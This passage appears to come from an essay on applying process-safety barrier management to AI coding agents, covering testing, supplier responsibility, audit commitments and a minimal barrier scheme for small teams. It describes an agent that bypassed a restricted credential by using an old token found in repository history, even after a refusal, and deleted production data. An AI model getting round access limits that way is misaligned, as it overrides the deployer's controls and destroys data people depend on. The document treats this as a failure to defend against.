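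The restricted credential worked as designed, but the agent bypassed it. If the team assumed that this barrier fails 1 time in 20, the real risk is 20 times the team's estimate, because the agent can always reach a usable token. Somebody may still be able to restore the data before the deletion delay ends.

In the register, the reviewer would have found an entry that lists a model upgrade as the change that ends it. The team could then have tested the new model before using it for real work, by hiding a decoy token in the history of a copied project and checking whether the agent used the token after a refusal.

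Even if the agent left the decoy alone in 20 runs, it might still take the decoy up to about 14% of the time. At 12 attempts a year, it might find the token once or twice. The team would do better to search old versions of files as well as current ones and revoke every token found. The register's entry about the agent's search habits gives the team a reason to look in places the old model ignored, although the team could not have learned about this particular token from the register.

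A team can also get an upgrade it didn't choose, if its software is set to use the latest version of a model or the provider switches models automatically. The team should specify an exact version where the provider allows this, and have the software send an alert when the log shows a different one.

### Who is responsible for shared protection

At least four parties each control part of what protects the example team's database. The model's developer influences what the agent tries to do, and the maker of the coding tool decides which commands trigger a confirmation prompt. The cloud provider determines what a token permits and whether a deletion is reversible. The team, as deployer, chooses the settings, issues the credentials and decides who is on call.

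An update by one party can remove protection that another relies on, as these invented examples show:

- **Model developer.** The team has a rule that blocks the delete command in the form the old model usually wrote it. The new model writes the command differently, so the rule no longer matches.
- **Tool maker.** An update replaces the approval prompt with an automatic reviewer. This may well be safer, but the team's measurements of how often its engineers refuse bad commands no longer apply.
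- **Cloud provider.** Customers complain that they have to detach copies before deleting a database, so the provider makes the delete command do both. The reporting copy stops protecting the team's data.

In each case, whoever makes the change might test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The cloud provider can't know that a customer benefits from an inconvenience, particularly if the customer doesn't know it either.

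Each party should be responsible for the parts it controls and for warning the others about changes. A party that plans to change what a token can do or how deletion works should announce it beforehand and make clear to customers that the change affects safety. Only the deployer can see how all the parts fit together, so the deployer has to check the combination. Offshore companies coordinate with suppliers too. For example, one of Hauge and Øien's sample requirements is that subcontractors' documentation agree with the installation's safety-critical procedures.

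A small team can't inspect a cloud provider's software or insist on advance notice of changes, but it can test how the software behaves. A script that repeats the empty-database test every week will reveal a change to the deletion delay, whoever made it and whether or not they announced it. A change could still go unnoticed for up to a week, which is a reason to run the script more often if that costs little.

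This division of work doesn't excuse a supplier whose product is dangerous by default. Railway, for example, conceded after the PocketOS deletion that its easiest way to create a token gave too much access. A supplier can fix such a default once for all its customers. Otherwise, each customer has to discover the problem separately.

### What current commitments require

In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies set up internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses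 whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and repairs. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

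The accord therefore calls for evidence that controls work, not just a written policy. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone has tested any controls.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and an auditor might judge controls that it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Process engineers would not accept a barrier as tested without knowing who tested it, how, and what the test left out.

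Even a rigorous audit under the accord might not help the example team much. The auditor would examine the developer's controls, but the team's danger came from an old token in its own repository.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the administration's AI task force also told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. Such reports would be valuable, but a deletion that failed because a laptop was logged in to the wrong account may not seem like rogue behaviour to anyone.

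Desai describes a certification that is closer to what a deployer needs. It is offered jointly by AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, and it combines an examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of process safety, but Anthropic once released a successor to its leading model after two and a half months. A customer who upgrades the day after a test could use the new model for almost a quarter before the next test, unless the upgrade triggers a retest.

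### A minimum version for a small team

Full barrier management takes a lot of work. Pitblado and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical North Sea installation has about 2,500 barrier elements to track across several databases. A team of five engineers can't afford the staff or the software for this, and if it tried, it would probably stop updating the register within months. An outdated register could be worse than none, because people might rely on it.

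The team can instead limit the work to actions it can't undo. Anthropic found that these made up 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, so this leaves out nearly everything an agent does. A minimum version could have five parts:

1. **A short list of irreversible actions.** For the example team, these are permanently deleting production data, deleting backups and sending customer records outside the company.
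2. **One designed barrier for each action, with a named owner.** It should work whatever the model decides, as a restricted credential does.
3. **A test of each barrier every month and after any change in the trigger table.** A script can run most of these tests.
4. **One shared file for overrides and incidental conditions.** Each override has an end time, and each condition names the change that would end it.
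5. **A brief review before any of those changes.** Someone other than the person proposing the change reads the file and can postpone the change until the team has run the relevant test.

This version omits the probability calculation, the status panel and the graded reviews. It also allows more harm that can be reversed, such as faulty code that an engineer has to undo, or an outage of a few hours. A hospital or a bank could less easily tolerate such an outage and would need a longer list.

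Deciding which actions are irreversible is the difficult part. Deleting a database is reversible only while the deletion delay works and someone responds in time, so the team should treat it as irreversible until a test has shown both. Some actions that are easy to undo also belong on the list because of what they make possible. An engineer can reverse a change to the agent's permissions in a minute, but the agent may use the new permissions within seconds.
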